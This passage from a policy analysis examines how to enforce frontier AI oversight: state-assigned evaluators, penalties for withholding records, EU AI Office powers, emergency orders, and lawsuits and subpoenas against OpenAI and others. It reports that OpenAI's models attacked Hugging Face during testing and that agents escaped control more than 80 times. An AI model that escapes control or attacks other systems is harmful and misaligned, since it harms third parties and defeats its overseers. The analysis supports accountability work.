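- They would have to report incidents such as the previous summer's losses of control within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, and whistleblowers would have stronger protection.

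According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems.

AB 1's political prospects look fairly good. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor, and the Assembly's speaker is a co-author. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Newsom's administration recommended in November that models be independently tested throughout training, development and deployment, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Becerra made that promise before AB 1 was introduced, so it does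 not commit him to this version. A federal draft that would suspend state laws on model development for three years could block parts of the bill, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

State assignment copies the most important feature of the Gujarat reform by preventing developers from rewarding lenient evaluators with another contract. It would also make permanent the kind of access that Anthropic now chooses to give METR's team. But independence also depends on who pays the evaluators, who can remove them, who reads their full reports and who checks their work, and Bauer-Kahan's summary does not specify any of these. The last column of the table below gives the arrangement for each that would best protect evaluators' independence.

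| | Compliance auditor (FRONTIER Act) | Licensed IVO (FRONTIER Act) | Embedded evaluator (ASSURE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The state |
| Who pays? | The developer, whatever the result | The developer | *Best: the state, from a compulsory levy on developers* |
| Who can dismiss? | The developer | The developer; the government can revoke the licence | *Best: the state alone, for published reasons* |
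| Who reads the full report? | The developer; contradictory clauses on the government | The developer and the government | *Best: the state and a legislative committee* |
| Who audits the auditor? | Nobody in particular | The Commerce Department; the GAO studies the market | *Best: a body outside the office that assigns evaluators* |

### Too few experts

All three designs need people who understand frontier models, few of whom work outside the companies. METR needed about eleven weeks to study a single question at Anthropic. An IVO would have to judge a developer's safeguards against every kind of catastrophic risk at least twice a year. Demand is also growing. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). Another California bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish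 monthly reports on their use of computing power and have someone independent verify them.

Auditors depend more on each client when there are few potential clients. An auditor in Gujarat that lost one plant could find another, but an IVO with two clients could lose half its income by offending one. Duflo and colleagues mention a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

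Having few auditors also weakens the threat to revoke a licence. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four global accounting firms could audit the largest companies. A government with two or three independent verification organisations (IVOs) might tolerate poor work from one because it had no replacement.

The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialised work, such as testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, to smaller organisations that follow the same rules on conflicts of interest. Governments could also reduce the number of experts needed by accepting one another's audits, provided that the auditor meets the strictest of their standards. Companies would then not need a separate audit for every state.

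### Job moves and capture

People who can audit a frontier developer can usually get a job at one, often for much more money. An evaluator who hopes to join the company may avoid embarrassing it, and one who has just left it may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues. The later jobs of several contributors to the report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues show that such moves are already common in AI policy. Moving between jobs is not evidence of bias, and former employees often know where to look for problems.

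A complete ban on such moves would therefore exclude many of the best candidates. A narrower rule could forbid evaluators from owning shares in a developer, or from evaluating one that employed them in the past two years. For moves from evaluator to developer, US accounting law offers a useful precedent. If a company hires as a senior finance executive someone who worked on its audit in the past year, the audit firm can no longer audit that company. This puts part of the burden of such a hire on the company, which must find a new auditor.

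State-assigned evaluators may come to share the company's view of what is reasonable, because they work beside its employees every day and depend on their help. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their experiment suggests that better incentives can overcome much of this problem, but its auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator might spend hundreds at one company. Regular rotation would help, although Gujarat's three-year limit achieved little without the other reforms.

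The state also has its own interests. According to the State of California, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there. A governor who wants to keep their jobs and taxes may prefer evaluators who raise few concerns, while other officials might want aggressive ones for political reasons. Fixed terms for evaluators, and a rule that nobody may edit their findings before a legislative committee sees them, would give some protection against both pressures.

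Developers have reasonable objections to having the state assign their auditors. An inexperienced evaluator could waste their engineers' time or misread a result, and each new person with access could leak a secret. A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for skill and good security. A law could let developers raise these concerns without giving them the final choice. They could object to a particular evaluator over a specific conflict of interest or security problem, and a judge or independent official would decide.

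A few changes would bring the FRONTIER Act much closer to the Gujarat model. The Commerce Department could assign an IVO to each very large developer for a fixed term, collect the fee itself and order a second team to repeat a random sample of the tests. With two or three licensed IVOs, the department would have few to choose from, but a developer could no longer choose the most lenient one.

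## Penalising refusal with information orders, fines and emergency powers

Even an auditor whom the state chooses and pays can do little if a developer withholds its records and suffers no penalty for it.

### Why refusal needs its own penalty

Suppose a regulator can fine a developer only for a substantive violation, such as inadequate safeguards. The regulator needs the developer's internal test results to prove the violation, so a developer with bad results does best to withhold them. A separate penalty for refusal solves this problem because the regulator only has to show that it requested information it was entitled to and did not receive it.

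The penalty should also cover incomplete and misleading answers. Otherwise, a company could avoid it by sending only press releases. The penalty should be about as large as the one for any violation the records might reveal. If the fine can reach 3% of turnover for a violation but only 1% for a refusal, a company that expects its records to prove a violation saves money by refusing.

Companies can object that penalising them for withholding information punishes them for defending themselves. European competition law has long compromised on this by letting the European Commission make a company hand over documents and answer factual questions, but not admit a violation. Requests can also be far too broad. A fair law would require a written request that names the material and its purpose, set a realistic deadline, protect legal advice, and let a judge narrow the request before penalties begin.

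### The European Union's powers, step by step

The EU's AI Act allows penalties for developers of general-purpose AI models who refuse outside scrutiny. Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. The enforcement powers apply wherever the developer has its headquarters.

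Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out most of the steps:

1. In a compliance dialogue, officials and the company discuss its practices informally. Nothing compels the company to answer.
2. An information request under Article 91 requires the company to supply documents such as technical documentation, summaries of training data and model reports. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.
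3. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
4. Under Article 93, it can require the company to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.
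5. In the most serious cases, it can require the company to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
6. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a developer before it reaches the last step. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, said that refusing a request, misleading the office or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. However, Article 101 applies the full 3% or €15 million to both, so a developer cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing to answer. Article 99 sets the lower figures for misleading answers to national authorities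 and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

The Act's main omission is a daily penalty. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can charge a platform up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it keeps refusing. Article 101 has no equivalent, so a developer that pays its fine and still refuses faces no further charge until the Commission completes another case. Market restrictions do not affect a model that the developer uses only internally.

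### What the AI Office has done so far

The office has mostly relied on the first step, dialogue. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the office will continue and perhaps intensify them, with formal powers to follow where dialogue is not enough. The Commission has held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic after cyber incidents involving their models, according to The Next Web. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have announced any fine, compulsory evaluation or market restriction under these powers.

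Dialogue can secure access to a model. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos, and the company agreed in June to share it, before the EU had the power to compel any developer to do so. The prospect of that power may have helped, but the public record does not show whether it did.

The Commission also started slowly under the Digital Services Act. It opened formal proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, but imposed no fines in the first year. It issued its first fine in December 2025, against X, partly over researchers' access to data. Christoph argues that the early proceedings still changed behaviour because other platforms could see the Commission making requests and publishing preliminary findings. When dialogues are private, other developers have much less to react to.

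He suggests that the office could send information requests to every company that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. This would reveal gaps early, and a routine request would not imply that the office suspected anyone of wrongdoing. The Commission has said that companies outside the code, the most prominent of which is Meta, can expect more requests.

The office has few people for this work. It had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to an official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, estimated that about 35 people worked on enforcement and wanted them to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

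Enforcement also carries political risk. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened tariffs. Officials considering a fine on OpenAI must expect a similar reaction.

### How large a penalty has to be

If a company cares only about money, a fine will deter it from withholding evidence only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than the gain from withholding. Suppose a developer gains $50 million by withholding a test result that would delay a launch, and the regulator has a 30% chance of finding out. The fine must then exceed $50 million ÷ 0.3, or about $167 million.

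A maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $300,000, which is far too little to deter this company. The fine would be too small even if detection were certain. A fine of $1 million a day becomes large enough to deter the company after 167 days, provided that it runs from the day the company began to withhold information. If it runs only from when the regulator discovers the withholding, a company that gives in within a week pays at most $7 million.

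The maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $900 million for a company with an assumed turnover of $30 billion. If the chance of detection is 30%, the expected cost of withholding information is $270 million. Withholding would become profitable only if that chance fell below about 6%. The regulator could impose less than the maximum, but at a 30% chance of detection, the fine would have to be nearly a fifth of the maximum to deter the company.

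Existing and proposed laws differ enormously by this measure:

| Law | Maximum penalty | For a company with $30 billion in turnover |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | $167 million after 167 days at the lower rate |
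| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $900 million |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion |
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of turnover, or 1% for withholding information, plus daily penalties | $1.8 billion, or $300 million |

Under laws that set fines per violation, the definition of a violation can matter more than the maximum fine for each one. If that maximum is $1 million, a developer that withholds 200 incident reports might owe up to $1 million or up to $200 million, depending on whether a court counts one violation or 200.

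The 30% chance of detection in the example applies to a company that hides evidence. When a company openly refuses a formal request, the uncertainty is over whether the regulator will impose a fine and collect it. If both were certain, a fine slightly above $50 million would be enough to deter refusal. For concealment, if the regulator detects 30% of cases but collects the fine in only half of the cases it detects, the chance of paying falls to 15% and the necessary fine rises to $333 million.

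This calculation leaves out other costs to the company. If exposure would also cost it $100 million in damaged reputation and lost contracts, the fine would only need to exceed $67 million. These losses lower the required fine by less when customers cannot easily switch, as in Burnat and Davidson's model.

It also treats the company as one person, although the executive who decides to withhold evidence rarely pays the fine. Personal liability would give that executive more reason to comply. Florida named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant when it sued the company in June 2026 over the marketing of ChatGPT to children, according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. The threat of personal liability can also lead executives to avoid learning about problems, so the law should punish deliberate ignorance as well.

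Under a flat cap, the maximum fine is the same for a company's tenth refusal as for its first. New York sets a higher cap for later violations, which makes repeated refusal somewhat more expensive. Companies also benefit from delay, because a fine paid after five years of appeals costs them less than the same fine paid today.

Finally, a company may gain far more than $50 million by withholding evidence. If the evidence could expose it to $500 million in other losses, the fine would have to exceed $1.67 billion to deter it, which is more than the AI Act allows in the example. A regulator may then need the power to stop the activity itself.

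### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would also create licensed verifiers, would give the US Secretary of Commerce such a power. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, its release or its internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the procedure:

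- The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too imminent. The order expires after 45 days.
- A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
- Each order must give its reasons and state what would end it. The Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed.
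- The developer can demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington and, after that, the appeals court there.
- Defying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance is a crime.

One continuing violation of a 45-day order could cost $450 million, well above the $167 million threshold. The Secretary would also have to send every order to Congress.

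The best argument for the emergency power is that it can be used faster than a court can act. California said in its later lawsuit that the attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI has said that it learned its models were responsible only after hearing from Hugging Face. A court case over whether the tests were safe would take months. Even an emergency order would probably not have stopped the first attack, since the bill gives verifiers up to 72 hours to refer a danger to the Secretary. But it could have barred OpenAI from repeating the tests until it had fixed the environment.

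The power would also be easy to misuse. An official acting on a preliminary judgement could shut down a model that many businesses rely on, or threaten to do so to punish a company for its politics. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* discusses the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which some commentators saw as political retaliation. The essay also argues that sanctions for ignoring legal orders should be proportionate, and that complete bans on online platforms probably are not, because they also restrict users' freedom of expression.

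The bill's time limits and court review address much of this objection. The bill would also bar other federal officials from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route, which would protect companies from improvised orders. These safeguards do nothing about the opposite danger, that a Secretary who wants American companies to stay ahead never issues an order.

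The government rightly bears the burden of proof, but the developer holds much of the evidence about a model's danger and can make the order harder to defend by withholding it. Congress could let the Secretary treat an unexplained refusal to produce safety records as grounds for a provisional order. The developer could end the order by producing the records, and the 45-day limit would reduce the harm if the Secretary was wrong.

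### The attorneys general and OpenAI

When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no American regulator had powers like the AI Office's, and SB 53 arguably did not even require OpenAI to report the attack. State attorneys general instead turned to general laws, mainly consumer protection laws.

| Date in 2026 | Office | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Iowa and 14 other states | Letter demanding that OpenAI preserve evidence |
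| 24 August | Alabama | Announcement of a subpoena under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act |
| September | California | Formal investigation, with a subpoena at the end of the month |
| Reported 2 November | Delaware | Investigative subpoena |
| 16 November | California | Lawsuit |

In the August letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), the 15 attorneys general listed 11 kinds of material for OpenAI to keep, including internal reviews and staff complaints about the safety of testing. They could not compel answers by letter, but they warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to sanctions for destroying evidence if a lawsuit followed. Such a letter costs little and takes little time, and a company that deletes records after receiving one will find it hard to claim the deletion was accidental. The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers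 and to stop the hacking tests until it could run them safely.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced the first subpoena in the table. The office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests and useful rules against evasion. For every document it withholds as privileged, OpenAI must give the date, author, recipients and grounds. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must identify who destroyed it, when and why. The people who compile the response must sign an affidavit of compliance.

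The subpoena also shows how an investigator can ask for too much. One request, for "all materials" relating to the unreleased model, would include the model's weights if read literally. Another requires OpenAI to name every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. The names would lead investigators to good witnesses, but OpenAI would first have to compile a list of its internal critics.

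California then subpoenaed OpenAI, as the state Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). By then, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI and other developers had also accepted a White House safety framework that included independent audits but was not legally binding.

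California and Delaware had both reviewed OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure in 2025, and California had obtained concessions that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Delaware served its subpoena a year after approving the change (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). A regulator has leverage to set conditions when a company needs its approval.

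California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI "thwarted" the state's investigation. The office says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The office also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

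OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab", according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to share information. No court had ruled on the claims by early December. OpenAI may have good reasons for some of the redactions, such as protecting the other companies its models attacked, but a judge can now examine them.

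The dispute shows the weakness of an ordinary subpoena. In California, a company that refuses one does not automatically owe a fine. The attorney general must ask a court to order compliance, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys that order. The state sued over the underlying conduct within about seven weeks of announcing its subpoena, and the lawsuit gives it a second way to demand the documents.

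The size of any penalty is hard to predict because the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. If it counted a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models may therefore matter more to the state than the money.

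### Clearview AI and the fines nobody could collect

Clearview AI, an American company, built its facial recognition database by copying billions of photographs from the internet. In 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million, and in 2024 the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million. The French authority had also ordered Clearview to stop collecting French residents' data and delete what it held, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it was late. In 2023 the authority charged Clearview a further €5.2 million for 52 days of delay.

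Clearview has largely avoided paying its European fines, partly because it disputes Europe's jurisdiction. It also has no European office whose assets an authority could seize, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' penalties. Since the chance that Clearview pays is close to zero, a higher maximum fine would do almost nothing to deter it.

European authorities and campaigners have since tried other approaches. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face fines for using Clearview, and began examining whether the company's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 a British appeals tribunal overturned a lower tribunal's ruling that the UK regulator had no jurisdiction over Clearview, and sent the case back. That month noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A conviction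 could affect the managers whenever they travelled to Europe, even if the company had no assets there.

The largest AI developers are easier to penalise because they have European customers and income to lose. The AI Act requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, which gives the AI Office someone to contact but does not guarantee that fines will be paid. A developer that publishes its model's weights online and sells nothing in Europe would be harder to penalise, like Clearview, and a recall could not retrieve copies already downloaded. Where a company has few local assets, a government could demand a deposit or a bond before letting it sell there.

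### Signs of weak enforcement

These signs can appear long before a serious accident:

- The regulator reports many dialogues but no written requests with deadlines.
- A deadline passes and nobody goes to court or opens a penalty case.
- The company's answers consist mostly of material it has already published.
- The maximum penalty for refusing is much lower than the penalty for what the records could prove.
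- A company's promise closes an investigation, but the promise has no date and no penalty for breaking it.
- The authority publishes the fines it has imposed but not the amount it has collected.
- The same company commits the same violation again and receives a similar fine.
- The regulator opens cases only after a victim or journalist has revealed the problem.

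## Using liability, court-ordered evidence and insurance

A person harmed by an AI system can sue the company without waiting for a regulator to act. The lawsuit may bring compensation and may also force the company to produce records that no regulator has requested. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to examine the company too, because an insurer that may have to pay for an accident wants to know how likely one is.

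### What a claimant has to prove

Three kinds of liability matter most for AI, and under each of them the claimant needs records that the company usually holds.

| Rule | What the claimant must prove | Company records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took less than reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Test results, staff warnings, the cost of safeguards it rejected |
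| Strict liability for unusually dangerous activities | The activity caused the harm, however careful the company was | Logs connecting the system to the harm |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | Design documents, earlier complaints, safer designs the company considered |

A company can be negligent even if it does what its competitors do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. The paper argues that voluntary AI standards similarly already have some legal force, because a court can use them as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

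Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later turned the comparison into a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a developer skips a $200,000 test that would have removed a 1% chance of a $100 million accident. The test would have prevented an expected loss of $1 million, so skipping it was negligent. But the claimant may not know that the test existed, what it cost, or how likely the developer's own staff thought the accident was.

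Causation can be even harder to prove. A chatbot's answers vary, and the developer may have changed the model since the harm, so someone who repeats the question may get a different answer. The claimant needs the original logs and perhaps an archived copy of the model.

### Discovery and Mobley v. Workday

Discovery can supply these records. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, send written questions and examine witnesses under oath. If a company disobeys a discovery order, the judge can treat disputed facts as proved against it. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the records would have hurt its case.

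However, the company can usually ask the judge to dismiss the case before discovery has produced much. To avoid dismissal, the claimant must already have enough facts to make the claim plausible. *Mobley v. Workday* shows how a claimant can find such facts outside the company.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023, and the judge dismissed his first complaint for lack of detail, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. His second complaint described an employer rejecting him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that rejections in the middle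 of the night suggested an automated decision.

The central legal question was whether a software supplier can be responsible for hiring decisions. Federal discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that this wording makes employers liable for their agents' actions but does not make the agents themselves liable. Lin disagreed, saying Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had handed the job of rejecting candidates to its software.

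Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical supplier that secretly programs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not be guilty of intentional discrimination because they would not know, and on Workday's reading of the law the supplier would escape liability too. But Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination and his claim that Workday was an employment agency. His surviving claims concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

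At this stage a judge assumes the claimant's facts are true, so Lin did not find that the software discriminated. But the ruling let the case proceed to discovery. In 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join the age claim and ordered Workday to identify customers that used its HiredScore AI features. More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she refused to remove claims under California law, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

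Workday is now trying to break up the group. In filings of 10 November 2026, it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

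In discovery, a court cannot order a company to produce records that nobody kept. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery did not include it. Employers may have had good reasons not to collect applicants' ages, but lawmakers who want discrimination claims to be testable need to require companies to keep the relevant data from the start.

### How companies can close discovery again

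Many companies' terms of service contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration usually allows less discovery and leaves little public record, and many clauses also stop customers from bringing claims as a group. Courts do not always enforce these clauses. According to Bot Mutiny, a federal judge refused to send a dispute about Grok subscriptions to arbitration because xAI's sign-up page did not display the terms clearly enough. Microsoft also failed to force a group of ChatGPT users into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. People who never signed up, such as the victim of a user's crime, usually have not agreed to an arbitration clause.

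A protective order is a reasonable way to address a company's worries about trade secrets, but it can keep evidence of danger from regulators and other victims, who then have to fight for the same documents themselves. Claimants can ask the judge for an order that lets them share documents with regulators and people bringing similar claims.

Companies can also pay claimants to settle on confidential terms. Accepting is often sensible for the claimant, who gets money sooner and avoids the risk of losing, but the public loses the evidence and any ruling that might have helped later claimants. Since 1990 Florida has restricted court orders and agreements that conceal public hazards, and other legislatures could do the same for AI.

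In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims, their families and the provincial government sued OpenAI in California over the shooter's use of ChatGPT, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. OpenAI asked the court to keep the conversations secret, but on 3 December a judge ordered their release.

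*Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the conversations in full. She found that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons for sealing them, and noted that news reports had already described many of them. She also rejected an argument based on a federal privacy law. Her order set 8 December for the release but keeps tactical advice, weapons instructions and some identifying details sealed. These redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested, protect the public from the most dangerous material without hiding how the chatbot behaved.

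OpenAI moved to dismiss the lawsuits on 7 December. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively and said ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI was defending itself with conversations it had earlier asked the court to seal. If the court had agreed, the public could not have checked either side's account.

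### Chatbot deaths and the speech defence

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. OpenAI mainly argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police. American law rarely requires anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime. One exception covers therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person, but OpenAI argues that this exception does not apply to a chatbot company. If the court agrees that OpenAI had no duty, it may never examine how carefully the company handled the shooter's account.

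When a chatbot's words contribute to a death, developers can also argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects those words as speech and gives users a right to receive them. Character.AI, which lets people talk to fictional characters, made this argument after the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued it over his suicide in 2024. She blamed the app's design rather than any opinion in the chatbot's replies.

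In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She let the product liability claims continue where they concerned the app's design. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle this case and several others without publishing the terms. As a result, no appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and other judges do not have to follow it.

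The speech defence has some merit. If every harmful sentence could lead to damages, developers might make chatbots refuse to discuss suicide, medicine or crime, even with people who needed the information. A claim about design is easier to justify because it can focus on choices such as engagement features, age checks and what happens after a user mentions suicide. The boundary between design and speech is not always clear, since a chatbot's design affects the public mainly through what it writes.

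Lawsuits against OpenAI are testing the same issues. A mother who sued in 2026 blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents claimants, announced further cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued the company the same month, four months after Florida did. The states mainly accuse it of making unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The speech defence is weaker against this accusation because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements.

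The evidence available to families varies widely. A person's ChatGPT account may contain the full conversation, which gives relatives a much better start than Mobley had. Bot Mutiny reports that a lawsuit over a 13-year-old's use of Google's Gemini relies on records from her school laptop, which show Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them. Even a complete conversation does not show what the developer's tests had found or whether its staff had warned about the problem.

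California has combined many of the private cases against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding. This can save claimants from each having to fight for the same internal documents. But the states' cases remain in nine separate courts.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. They cite recent cyberattacks by AI systems and executives' own warnings that the technology could one day destroy humanity (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state's attorney general has also used against OpenAI. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence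 (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*).

No defendant had responded by 13 November, and no court had ruled. The companies can point out that private groups can use this statute only if they lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. They could add that California's legislature chose in SB 53 to regulate frontier development rather than forbid it, and a judge may think that elected lawmakers should decide whether to stop a whole industry. The plaintiffs can answer that courts regularly order companies to stop unlawful conduct, and that compensation would be useless after a catastrophe.

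A complete halt seems unlikely. The case could still produce important evidence if it survives a motion to dismiss, because the plaintiffs could seek the internal assessments behind the executives' warnings. But it may also discourage such warnings, because lawyers will advise executives to keep quiet if public warnings become the main evidence against the companies that issue them.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

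American claimants get broad discovery but usually have to prove a defect even after a company has obstructed their search for evidence. In much of Europe, claimants traditionally had weaker rights to the other side's documents. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives them a right to evidence and counts refusal against the defendant.

The Directive covers products that companies put on the EU market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May changed the date from 9 December, which had left a one-day gap between the old and new rules. Software now counts as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, but the rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Since the 1985 rules still cover older products, courts will have to decide when a heavily updated chatbot counts as a new product.

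A claim works as follows:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. Under Article 9, the court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which prevents it from burying the claimant in raw data.
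3. If the company does not disclose the evidence, Article 10 makes the court presume that the product was defective.
4. The claimant must still prove the damage and that the defect caused it. The court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that typically results from the defect.
5. The company can rebut either presumption, though it will usually need evidence to do so.

Disclosure may not be enough if the product is too complex for the claimant to understand. Article 10 therefore has another presumption for claimants who face excessive technical or scientific difficulty and can show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes how EU judges had already moved in this direction in 2017, when they let national courts infer a vaccine's defect from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific agreement.

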